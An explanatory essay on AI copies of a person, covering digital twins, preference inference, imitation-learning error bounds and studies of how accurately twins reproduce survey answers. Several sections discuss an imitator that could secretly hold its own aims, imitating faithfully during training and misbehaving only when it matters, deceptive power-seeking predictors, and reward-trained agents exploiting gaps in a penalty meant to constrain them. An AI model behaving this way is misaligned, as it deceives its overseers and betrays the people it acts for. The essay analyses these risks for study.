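# AI Copies of a Person: Does an Agent Built from Someone's Data or Mind Share Their Values?

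## Copies of a person and what it means to share values

An AI copy of a person is a computer program built to resemble a particular human being, the original. It may answer questions as the original would, write in the original's style or act on the original's behalf. Social scientists make such copies to test survey questions before asking people, and other researchers have made them to help the elderly. Philosophers and AI researchers have also long discussed a more thorough kind of copy, a program that reproduces the workings of someone's brain. Whether any of these copies wants what the original wants depends on how it was made and on what one means by values.

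### How people make copies

The simplest method is to give an AI system text about a person without changing the system itself. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text in reply to a text called the prompt. Someone can make a digital twin by filling the prompt with one person's data (survey answers, interviews, messages, writings, recorded choices) and adding an instruction to answer as that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made twins of 1,052 American adults this way. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers then put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer questions that the participant had answered separately.

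Developers can also make a trained twin by altering the model itself. They train it further on one person's traces (fine-tuning), which adjusts its weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on, to make it act more like that person. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes a twin made by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mimic how an individual talks. The training data were transcripts of conversations, marked to show the timing and rhythm of speech. Both kinds of twin are built on a base model that had its own knowledge and tendencies before it received any personal data.

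To make an emulation, someone would have to scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a program that simulates them closely enough to think and act as that person would. An emulation of a retired pianist, for example, would remember her first teacher and still dislike Liszt. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but digital twins and trained twins already exist.

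Copies also differ in how much of a person they capture. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) describes "plausible partial clones" and warns against confusing likeness to a particular person with general human-likeness. A chatbot with a made-up character can pass for human while resembling no particular person. Brunet also treats likeness as relative to the judge and the test, since a spouse will notice things that a stranger cannot. Sounding like someone is weak evidence that a copy agrees with them, because a copy can be better in one respect than in another. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods that look up a person's stored material did better on opinions and preferences.

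### What "values" can mean

Suppose a company builds a copy of Mara, a doctor, from twenty years of her email. Mara would like the copy to answer her letters, pay her bills, and give to charity within a budget, and it may one day have to arrange her father's care. Before she gives it her bank password, she wants to know whether it shares her values.

An agent's values are, roughly, what it cares about and would act on across situations, as distinct from its style, knowledge or individual opinions. There are several places to look for them. One is what Mara says, and she has told friends in many emails that the rich owe more to the poor abroad. Another is the pattern of what she does, and her bank statements show that most of her donations go to the hospital where she trained. A third is what she would endorse if she had the relevant facts and time to think. She might be embarrassed by the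 statements and change her giving, or she might decide that loyalty to the hospital matters more to her than she had admitted.

Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys made their AI twins better at predicting a participant's attitudes and personality, but no better at predicting choices in five economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting these choices was 0.27 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.29 for twins given the full interview and survey data, which is not a significant difference. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The model also contributed to the errors, because the twins tended to make the choice that earns most, whatever they had read about the person. The result gives reason to doubt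 that a record of what people say is enough to reproduce what they do, but it does not show that the participants were insincere.

Choices are an imperfect guide too. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts these with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It names five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Mara's pension is in the default fund because she never opened the letter. A copy that inferred her wishes from her finances would keep choosing that fund for her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks on links,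 and adds that preferences can be adaptive, as when someone stops wanting what they have no hope of getting.

So an agent with wide discretion over someone's affairs should probably follow what that person would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes instructions, intentions, desires and values as things an AI agent might follow, and observes that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. But nobody has a record of what Mara would endorse on reflection, except on the few matters where she has reflected and written down her conclusions. One has to infer the rest from her words and choices, and two careful people might infer different things.

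### How psychologists measure values

Psychologists aim more modestly to find out which broad goals matter most to a person. The best-known account is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Values therefore differ from attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions or objects, and from traits, since someone may prize creativity without being creative.

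Schwartz's theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people one deals with often, and universalism is concern for all people and nature. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Power, for example, is opposite universalism and benevolence. Most people rate most of the ten as at least mildly important. The order in which a person ranks the values characterises that person, and it shows when an action serves one value at the expense of another.

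Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read one- or two-sentence descriptions of people, such as a man who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things. For each one they answer "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Researchers average the answers for each value, then correct for the respondent's tendency to rate everything high or low, because only the relative importance of the values matters. A later version measures 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it with 53,472 respondents and found that it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

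These are self-reports, but they are related to behavior. In one experiment that Schwartz describes, 90 participants divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative division, compared with 35% to 43% of those with other combinations of ratings. This large difference appeared only when Schwartz considered the two competing values together. Benevolence alone had a correlation of 0.38 with cooperation, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. Someone who knew Mara's exact value profile would still mispredict her behavior fairly often.

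### How well people match themselves

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, which complicates any comparison between a copy and its original. Test-retest reliability measures how closely a person's answers match when they are asked the same questions again some time later. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) reports test-retest correlations for the ten values in two groups of students. They ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security after two weeks in Israel, and from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement after six weeks in Germany. A correlation of 1 would mean that the students kept exactly the same relative positions. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of the general survey questions two weeks later. Some of the mismatch is carelessness or real uncertainty,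 and some may be a change of mind.

A person's own consistency limits how often a faithful copy can match her answers. Suppose that Mara, asked on five occasions whether a doctor may ever lie to a patient, says no four times and yes once, depending on her week. Two of her own answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a copy that reproduced her wavering perfectly would agree with her equally often. A program that always said no would agree with her 80% of the time, but it would miss the fact that she sometimes says yes. Neither can match her every time. Retest reliability is therefore a ceiling for a faithful imitation, but for a forecast it is a benchmark, the word Park and colleagues use, and can be exceeded.

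Researchers often state a twin's accuracy as a share of the human retest figure; *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), for example, gives about 87.7% for one large set of twins. But guesses made without any knowledge of the individual can also score high on this measure. In the data of Park and colleagues, giving every participant the most common answer in the sample was right 59.3% of the time, which is three quarters of the retest figure. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found, with personality questionnaires, that a low average error does not prove individualised behaviour. A high score therefore has to be compared with this baseline as well as the retest figure. Even then, the score only measures how well a copy reproduces a person's answers, and a person can give the same flattering account of themselves year after year.

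### Predicting, imitating and caring

Suppose that every December Mara is tired, can't refuse a colleague, and agrees to extra shifts that she regrets by January. A program that predicts Mara's behavior forecasts that she will say yes. An imitator, a system trained to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation, writes the email and says yes for her. An agent that cares about what Mara cares about might decline, or ask her first, because it values the evenings with her family that she keeps losing. For most of the year, the predicted email, the imitator's email and the caring agent's email would be identical.

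An agent "cares" about certain ends, in this sense, if it chooses its actions by whether they serve those ends and looks for another way when the usual one fails, whether or not it has feelings. An agent can predict a person well whatever its own ends are. For example, a swindler who has studied Mara for months may predict her very well and use those predictions to cheat her.

Most work on twins concerns prediction or imitation. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin's task as "to answer new questions as that person would". In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected questionnaire profiles from 959 Americans and selected 152 that differed widely. For each request for advice, their system picks the two relevant values that rank highest for the user and steers the model's answer towards them. They state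 that they are not trying to predict what the user would choose. Their approach is closer to what Mara needs, since good advice may depart from her habits. But they assess the priorities expressed in the advice, and a model can write benevolent advice without having a settled tendency to act benevolently once it has the bank password.

### The argument from origin

The case for trusting Mara's copy usually goes like this. The copy came from Mara. Mara holds certain values. So the copy holds them. As it stands the conclusion does not follow, for a biography also comes from a person, and so does a child. What is missing is a premise about the route from person to agent, and that premise has five parts:

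1. The record contains the values. *Synthetic Personalities* calls every digital twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Mara's email is mostly about work. What she wants for her father she told him on the telephone.

2. The building process carries them over. A model may pick up her greetings and her jokes and fill in her priorities with whatever the base model would have said about a doctor of her age.

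3. The agent acts on them beyond familiar cases. Nothing in twenty years of email resembles the day when a clinic offers her father a risky experimental treatment and wants an answer by noon.

4. Values that mention "me" point where the original wants. Mara wants to keep her good name and to stay alive. If the copy has taken over these self-regarding values, they may now concern the copy.

5. The values last. The company will replace the base model, new messages will come in, and Mara herself will change.

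The argument fails if any one of these five points fails. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The 90% figure is made up and the points are surely not independent, but the calculation shows why a copy that seems convincing at every stage may still deserve less trust than it gets.

The weak points also differ with the kind of copy. An emulation, if anyone could make one, would have little trouble with the record, because whatever values Mara has are presumably in her brain. The problem of "me" would be most serious for an emulation, since it would remember being Mara, and philosophers' theories of identity differ on whether it would still be her. For a twin made from her email, the first doubt is whether the record captures her values.

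## Why copying behaviour need not copy aims

Suppose a program knew what Mara would do in every possible situation. To look after her interests rather than copy her behaviour, it would still have to work out what she was trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone, however much of it there is, cannot determine this. A developer could instead build an imitator that does what Mara does without working out her aims. But imitators make mistakes, and even one that makes very few may work quite differently from Mara.

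### Many aims fit one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns those numbers into behaviour, and it includes the person's good sense, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Mara's behaviour is therefore compatible with any set of desires, if we also assume suitable mistakes in how she pursues them.

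Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to her habit of accepting extra shifts in December, and the bottom row adds what a friend of hers might say.

| What Mara wants | How she chooses | What a copy that served this want would do |
|---|---|---|
| To say yes (yes = 1, no = 0) | Picks the highest number | Accept every shift |
| Not to say yes (yes = −1, no = 0) | Picks the lowest number | Refuse every shift |
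| Nothing (yes = 0, no = 0) | Says yes whatever the numbers are | Anything at all |
| Evenings with her family, and the good opinion of colleagues | Weighs the two, but gives in when tired | Decline, or ask her first |

All four predict the same email to the colleague, and more evidence of this kind does not help tell them apart. In January Mara emails her sister that she will never do it again, but that email is another action, and someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted could have written it too. Watching a rational agent in enough different environments resolves some other ambiguities about what it wants, but this does not work if the observer does not know how rational the agent is.

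When several explanations fit the data, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Mara's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three odd explanations need little more than that description, plus a few lines of code for "pick the highest number" or "ignore the numbers". The friend's explanation needs more, because it has to specify how tired Mara must be before she gives in, and how much a colleague's opinion weighs against an evening at home. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect what people will pay. A full account of a person's wants and errors would have to explain why anchoring seems stronger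 for chocolate than for wine.

They proved that the odd explanations are close to the simplest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with informal arguments. The problem remains even if the conjecture is wrong. Reversing both halves of the friend's explanation gives one in which Mara dislikes her family's company and her planner works against her wishes in every respect. This version is about as simple as the original, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them.

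### What knowledge of people adds

Nobody who knows Mara would take the reversed version seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge each other's wants and errors, and that their judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people usually want rest, and another that a considered refusal is better evidence of someone's wishes than a yes given when tired. With a few such assumptions, an observer can use people's behaviour as evidence of what they want.

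A language model has probably absorbed many of them, since novels, letters and advice columns are full of people explaining one another. If asked why a tired doctor keeps accepting extra shifts, it is likely to mention guilt and exhaustion, and very unlikely to suggest that she systematically does the opposite of what she wants. I think this is a good reply to the theorem as a practical worry, because nobody builds a copy from behaviour without any other knowledge of people.

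The reply assumes that the usual explanation is right about Mara in particular. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If most people think a doctor who works every Christmas is avoiding her family, a model may conclude that Mara is too. The reply also assumes that the agent acts on what it knows. A model might describe Mara's wishes perfectly, as a swindler could, and still choose its actions by some other standard.

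Better evidence might come from inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand, and decides to call his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases but reaches the decision through different calculations, so someone who could read those calculations would know her motive. To read them, though, that person would have to know what each part refers to, such as which part represents Bob's confidence, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

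### Small errors that grow

An imitator does not have to infer a person's aims. If it always did exactly what Mara would have done, the results would be as good by her values as if she had acted herself, even if nobody could say what those values were. But no real imitator is exact, and a small error rate can do more damage than one would expect.

Suppose a developer trains an imitator on situations that Mara has met, and it makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of them. Over T steps it can make more than eT mistakes because, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, an imitator's choices affect the situations it meets next. If the copy sends Mara's sister a curt email, she may send a hurt reply, and nothing in twenty years of friendly email shows how Mara would answer it. The copy has to guess, and a bad guess takes the exchange further from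 anything in the record. Ross and Bagnell proved that if the loss at each step is at most 1, the copy's expected total loss exceeds Mara's by at most eT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result and note that some problems reach this limit.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, eT is 0.1 and eT² is 10. In the worst case, the average error of 0.001 comes from a 10% chance of error at the first step and none at the others. If the imitator never recovers from a bad start, it has a 10% chance of getting all 100 steps wrong, which is 10 mistakes on average. In a less extreme example that Ross and colleagues mention, a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. Their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same figures, 47 times the simple estimate of 0.1.

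Many mistakes are easier to repair than this. The sister may forgive a curt letter, for example. Ross and colleagues propose a training method that makes use of the chance to recover. The imitator acts, the expert says what she would have done in the situations it reached, and the developer adds her answers to the training data and repeats the process. If making a mistake and then returning to Mara's way of doing things never adds more than u to the total loss, an imitator with error rate e in the situations it actually meets has an extra loss of at most ueT. The method requires Mara to correct the copy's mistakes, which she cannot do after her death.

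Squared growth is also less inevitable than researchers once thought. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitators trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more the less probability it gave to what the expert did. They proved that, for a given number of demonstrations, an imitator's shortfall grows only in proportion to T if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the imitator applies a single learned policy at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse relative to the expert. But if the expert's choices are partly random, squared growth can remain unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Mara gives different answers to the same question in different weeks, so an imitator of her falls into this less favourable case.

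### An imitator that asks

Most of these proofs assume that the imitator can start again after each attempt, but Mara cannot restart a quarrel with her sister. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator for a world that never resets. It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight, which rises or falls with how well the model predicts her. At each step it consults only the candidates with the highest weights and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks her what to do.

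Suppose a clinic offers Mara's father an experimental treatment, and two leading candidate models of Mara remain. One gives a 70% probability that she would accept and 30% that she would decline, while the other gives 40% and 60%. The imitator accepts with probability 40%, declines with probability 30%, and asks Mara with the remaining 30%. The probability that it asks rises with the disagreement between the models, from zero when they agree completely to 100% when they disagree completely.

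Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often, and that with high probability the true model of the demonstrator stays among the leading candidates. When it does, they could also bound the chance of any event that would have been very unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Nobody has to list the bad events in advance or say what makes them bad. If Mara would almost never sell her father's house without telling him, the copy is unlikely to do so either.

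They also ran a toy simulation in which an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models of her. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked her an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

The proofs hold only if the list of candidates includes the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. Someone must also set the cut-off for leading candidates well below the true model's starting weight, which nobody knows. The result about unlikely events also holds only if the world responds to the imitator's actions exactly as it would to the demonstrator's. That condition fails once Mara's sister learns that she has been writing to a program.

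The bounds are very loose. Even in an easy case, with two possible actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of one half for the true model and a cut-off of 0.01, the limit on questions allows the imitator to ask at every step. The limit on bad events falls below 100% only for events that Mara would cause with a probability of less than about 1 in 10^4,600. So the theorem shows that careful imitation is possible in principle in a world without second chances, but it gives no useful assurance about a copy with a hundred letters to answer. The toy simulation went much better than the bounds require, though its list included the true employee.

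### How safe is imitation?

Some researchers hope only that a very capable imitator would not destroy humanity. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue for this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator is likely to imitate humans well.

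I find this argument convincing for an imitator that keeps imitating well in every situation that matters. But its standard is only that the copy not threaten humanity, which is much lower than Mara's. A copy could meet that standard and still empty her bank account. The argument is also less reassuring about an imitator that imitates well in familiar situations and then meets an unfamiliar one.

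Cohen and Hutter are less optimistic about a related case. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), they and two co-authors examine a common way of making AI agents from language models. Developers first train a model to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for getting results, and add a penalty for straying too far from the original predictor. The penalty is supposed to keep the agent to things a person might do.

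Suppose a company makes a copy of Mara in this way and rewards it for keeping her bills low. One hypothesis is that Mara will go on as before. Another is that she will do so until her father first needs a nursing home, and will then do whatever costs least. He has never needed one, so her letters fit both hypotheses equally well. An ideal predictor gives the second less weight because it takes longer to state. If it takes 20 extra bits, its weight is about a millionth of the first's, and more letters of the same kind will not reduce it. A pure imitator would act on the second hypothesis about one time in a million. An agent that seeks reward can deliberately act on it, and the penalty for doing so is modest and fixed.

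Cohen and colleagues proved that the size of the penalty does not depend on how much training data the predictor has had. New data rule out some simple events as triggers, because those events are no longer unprecedented, but simple events that have never happened run out extremely slowly. The proof concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run. To see whether the problem arises in practice, they trained a language model with rewards and a penalty of this kind. It exploited simple behaviours that the predictor had not firmly ruled out, and they describe the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". They suggest using the imitator that asks for help as the predictor, since it would consult Mara about the nursing home, but they do not yet have a practical version of it.

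The two papers are compatible, since one is about pure imitators and the other is about agents that also pursue a reward. A copy with a job to do may well pursue a reward too.

### The actress

An imitator might copy Mara with hardly any mistakes and still be nothing like her inside. According to *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, compares such an imitator to an alien actress, who must be smarter than you to predict what you will do. An actress can also play a part without wanting what the character wants. If training on Mara's letters produced a mind like that, it could write just as she does but care about entirely different things.

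Predicting Mara may take more ability than being Mara, and Wyeth explains why by comparing the two tasks. Mara only has to write one letter, but training scores the imitator by the probability it assigned to that letter, so the imitator must estimate how likely she was to write this one out of all those she might have written. Suppose the letter so far contains ten places where she was equally likely to choose either of two phrases. It could have gone 1,024 ways, and a simulation of Mara would reproduce the actual one about once in 1,024 runs. Using the simulation to estimate what she would write next would mean discarding all the other runs and repeating the process many times. More sophisticated methods also tend to need much more computation as the possibilities multiply. A program with limited computing power therefore needs shortcuts, and finding good ones may require a different and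 more capable kind of thinking than hers.

This is a good argument that prediction can be harder than simulation, but it does not show that the predictor wants anything beyond accurate predictions. Wyeth, who accepts the argument, leaves that open. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) say that a language model might be, among other things, a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator with a repertoire of humans, an agent that aims at accurate predictions, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. They add that knowing only that a model learned by predicting does not rule out any behaviour in situations unlike those in its training. They are still fairly hopeful about predictors, because accurate prediction is a simple goal and may be easier to instil than most.

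Cohen and Hutter paraphrase and answer two of Yudkowsky's arguments. The first is that a good predictor must decide what to think about, and a component that makes these decisions to improve accuracy would find that it could do better with all the world's resources. They reply that, in this component's experience, its choices would only ever have affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest account of its powers that fits this experience is that they extend no further, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world. The second argument is that an imitator of people who plan must contain a planner, which would find that taking control is the best way to reach its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and an account of their effects, and produces only a plan. Working out how Mara would get her father a hospital appointment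 does not make any part of the imitator try to get one.

Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that contains an agent with its own ends. Like an actress, the agent imitates people faithfully during training, so that training will leave it unchanged, and misbehaves only when it matters. They point out that another part of the program would have to work out what a person would do, and that during training the agent itself would only approve the result every time. They say that this takes no intelligence, and that training should put the part of the program the agent occupies to better use.

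These replies make a scheming imitator look less likely, although Cohen and Hutter admit that their answer to the last story is not conclusive. The point about experience is weaker for a copy in use than for a program training on old letters, because a copy that sends letters and reads the answers regularly gets evidence of its effects. None of the replies gives a reason to think the imitator cares about Mara's father. They concern the danger that it has harmful aims of its own, and an imitator without such aims may still share none of Mara's.

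### Making Mara easier to predict

Wyeth would prefer the imitator to contain a simulation of Mara rather than an actress, partly because he expects an emulation to care about its original. He argues that predicting Mara is harder than simulating her because she might have written many different letters. If she were deterministic, so that the same inputs always led to the same act, a single run of a simulation would show what she would do next, and predicting her would be no harder than simulating her. Wyeth infers that when prediction is nearly perfect, training may no longer favour an actress over a simulation.

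Wyeth therefore proposes to make the person easier to predict by giving the imitator recordings from Mara's brain and body as well as her actions. With very recent recordings, the imitator could simply detect a choice that her brain had already made. So its developers would supply older and older recordings as training went on, until the imitator had to work out the choice itself. Wyeth would also train the imitator from scratch instead of adapting a large language model, so that it would be unlikely to start out much more capable than the person.

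He is right about the costs for a deterministic agent. But if an actress and a simulation predict equally well, that removes only one reason to expect the actress, and training could still produce something that is neither. His method of preventing cheating also brings back part of the original problem. If the recording is an hour old, Mara could again write many different letters, depending on who has telephoned since. She stays predictable only if the imitator also receives everything that has reached her in that hour. Wyeth acknowledges this and calls it the biggest obstacle to his proposal. Training would need a very carefully constructed environment, and he does not know how difficult that would be to arrange.

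The proposal is an untested sketch, and it requires much more than anyone building a copy today is likely to have. A company that fine-tuned a large language model on Mara's email would be doing nearly the opposite of what Wyeth recommends, because it would have no data from her brain and would start from a model that already contained far more knowledge than she has.

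## Twins made by giving a language model a person's answers

Researchers have made digital twins of several thousand volunteers and compared the twins' answers to new questions with the volunteers' own. Some report that the twins match people's answers almost as often as people repeat their own answers when asked again, while others report that the twins barely improve on a model with no personal data. Much of the difference between these results comes from which questions the researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

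### From a person to a prompt

Park and colleagues interviewed their 1,052 participants and also gave them a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey of attitudes. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used only questionnaires. Their public dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. Answering them took each person nearly two and a half hours over four sessions. More than half of the questions concern personality, and the rest cover demographic facts, cognitive ability, economic preferences, prices and common errors of judgement. *Synthetic Personalities* used existing data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has run for 41 years and in 2023 alone collected more than 900 answers per person.

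In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a large test of Twin-2K-500 described below, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) pasted a person's whole record, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt, followed by a new survey with the person's answers removed. The model filled in the survey, and a program checked the form of every answer and asked the model again if one was invalid.

The test is fair only if the prompt does not already contain the answers. Park and colleagues removed each target question from the record before asking it, and for personality they removed every question about the same trait. They also screened 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions as a result. The interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example,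 someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. For the other questions, the model had to rely mostly on what similar people tend to say.

Twins built from a long record are only slightly more accurate than twins built from a short one. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the share of survey questions that the twins answered correctly fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long did about as well as the full record. In the German data, accuracy rose with the number of past answers in the prompt, but only slightly after the first three quarters.

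These results are averages over many general questions. One sentence about Mara's father would hardly affect them, but it might determine what a copy does about his care. So the results show that a short record is enough for a rough likeness, but the rest of the record may still be useful.

### Two ways to score a twin

Park and colleagues count a twin's survey answer as correct only if it is the exact option the person picked. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model, twins given only demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, about one percentage point better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Twins given the interview were right 69.4% of the time, and twins given the interview and survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. When retested, the participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

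In an earlier version of the study, which used the older model GPT-4o, the twins' accuracy was 85% of the retest figure. With the newer model, it is about 87% for interviews and 92% for interviews and surveys together. Toubia and colleagues reported a similar result for Twin-2K-500, where the twins' accuracy was 72%, or 88% of the retest figure for that dataset. But Peng and colleagues point out that this first test did not include a comparison with twins given only demographic facts. It also used well-known experiments, whose results may have been in the base model's training data.

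The other common measure gives partial credit for close answers. It divides the gap between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. If Mara answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This is a sensible measure of error, but cautious guesses near the middle of the scale score well. If people's answers were spread evenly over the seven options, a program that always answered 4 would average 0.71 without any information about them.

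Researchers use correlation to test whether the twins differ from each other in the way the people do. For a given question, they check whether the people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means that the answers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no such relation. Twins can do well on one of the two measures and fail completely on the other, as in this invented example. Each cell gives the person's answer and then the twin's, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

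| Statement | Mara | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn to be honest | 7, twin 6 | 6, twin 7 | 5, twin 6 |
| The rich should give more to the poor abroad | 5, twin 4 | 4, twin 5 | 3, twin 4 |
| Breaking a promise is fine if nobody finds out | 1, twin 2 | 2, twin 1 | 3, twin 2 |

Every twin is one point off on every question, so each has an accuracy of 0.833. But Mara and Chloe disagree more than any other pair, and their twins give identical answers. On each of the three questions, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is exactly zero, so the twins don't help show which of the three people cares most about the poor abroad.

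Correlating each person's answers with their twin's across the questions instead gives 0.98 for Mara, 0.98 for Ben and 0.87 for Chloe. These figures are high because the twins rate honesty above promise-breaking, as nearly everyone does. Unlike correlating across people, this method raises a twin's score for matching what people have in common.

Real data show the same gap. Park and colleagues compared each participant's choices in economic games with those of a twin made from the participant's interview. The correlation averaged 0.48 across the five games, but only 0.11 across people within a single game. Twins made only from demographic facts did better on the first measure (0.56) and worse on the second (0.04). When the participants played the games again, their choices correlated with their earlier ones at 0.90 and 0.44. So the twins reproduced differences in generosity between games,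 but very little of the difference between people.

Correlation can also improve without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose the three twins had answered 6, 5 and 4 on giving to the poor abroad. Each would still be one point off, but they would now be in the right order, and the correlation would be 1. Both measures matter for Mara's purposes, because accuracy shows how far the twin's answers are from hers, and correlation across people helps show whether her record brought them any closer than a stranger's would have.

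### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies came from researchers in different fields and measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the outcomes, putting them on public record in advance. Each twin, made with GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions as the person it copied. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026.

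| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given the person's full record was only 0.014 more accurate than one given no information about the person. It was 0.002 more accurate than one given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance.

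The record helped more with correlation, raising it from 0.145 to 0.197. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues liken it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model with no personal data scores above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

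Even the twins' group averages were often wrong. They differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out people's answers are. The researchers calculated that asking about ten people would give an equally good estimate of the human average.

These weak results could come from the model or from the record. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical program to predict each outcome from the same records. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as the program did after learning from about 180 people, which is impressive for a model that had seen no answers to the question.

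A good part of the problem, then, seems to be that five hundred answers to respected psychological questionnaires contained only limited information about what these people would say in a new situation. Some of what they said may also have depended on the day, and no record could have predicted that.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues call the first pattern they found in the errors insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a twin with the full record were on average 0.252 away from the person's answers but 0.175 away from those the model gave with no personal data. They conclude that the base model keeps too much influence over the twins' answers.

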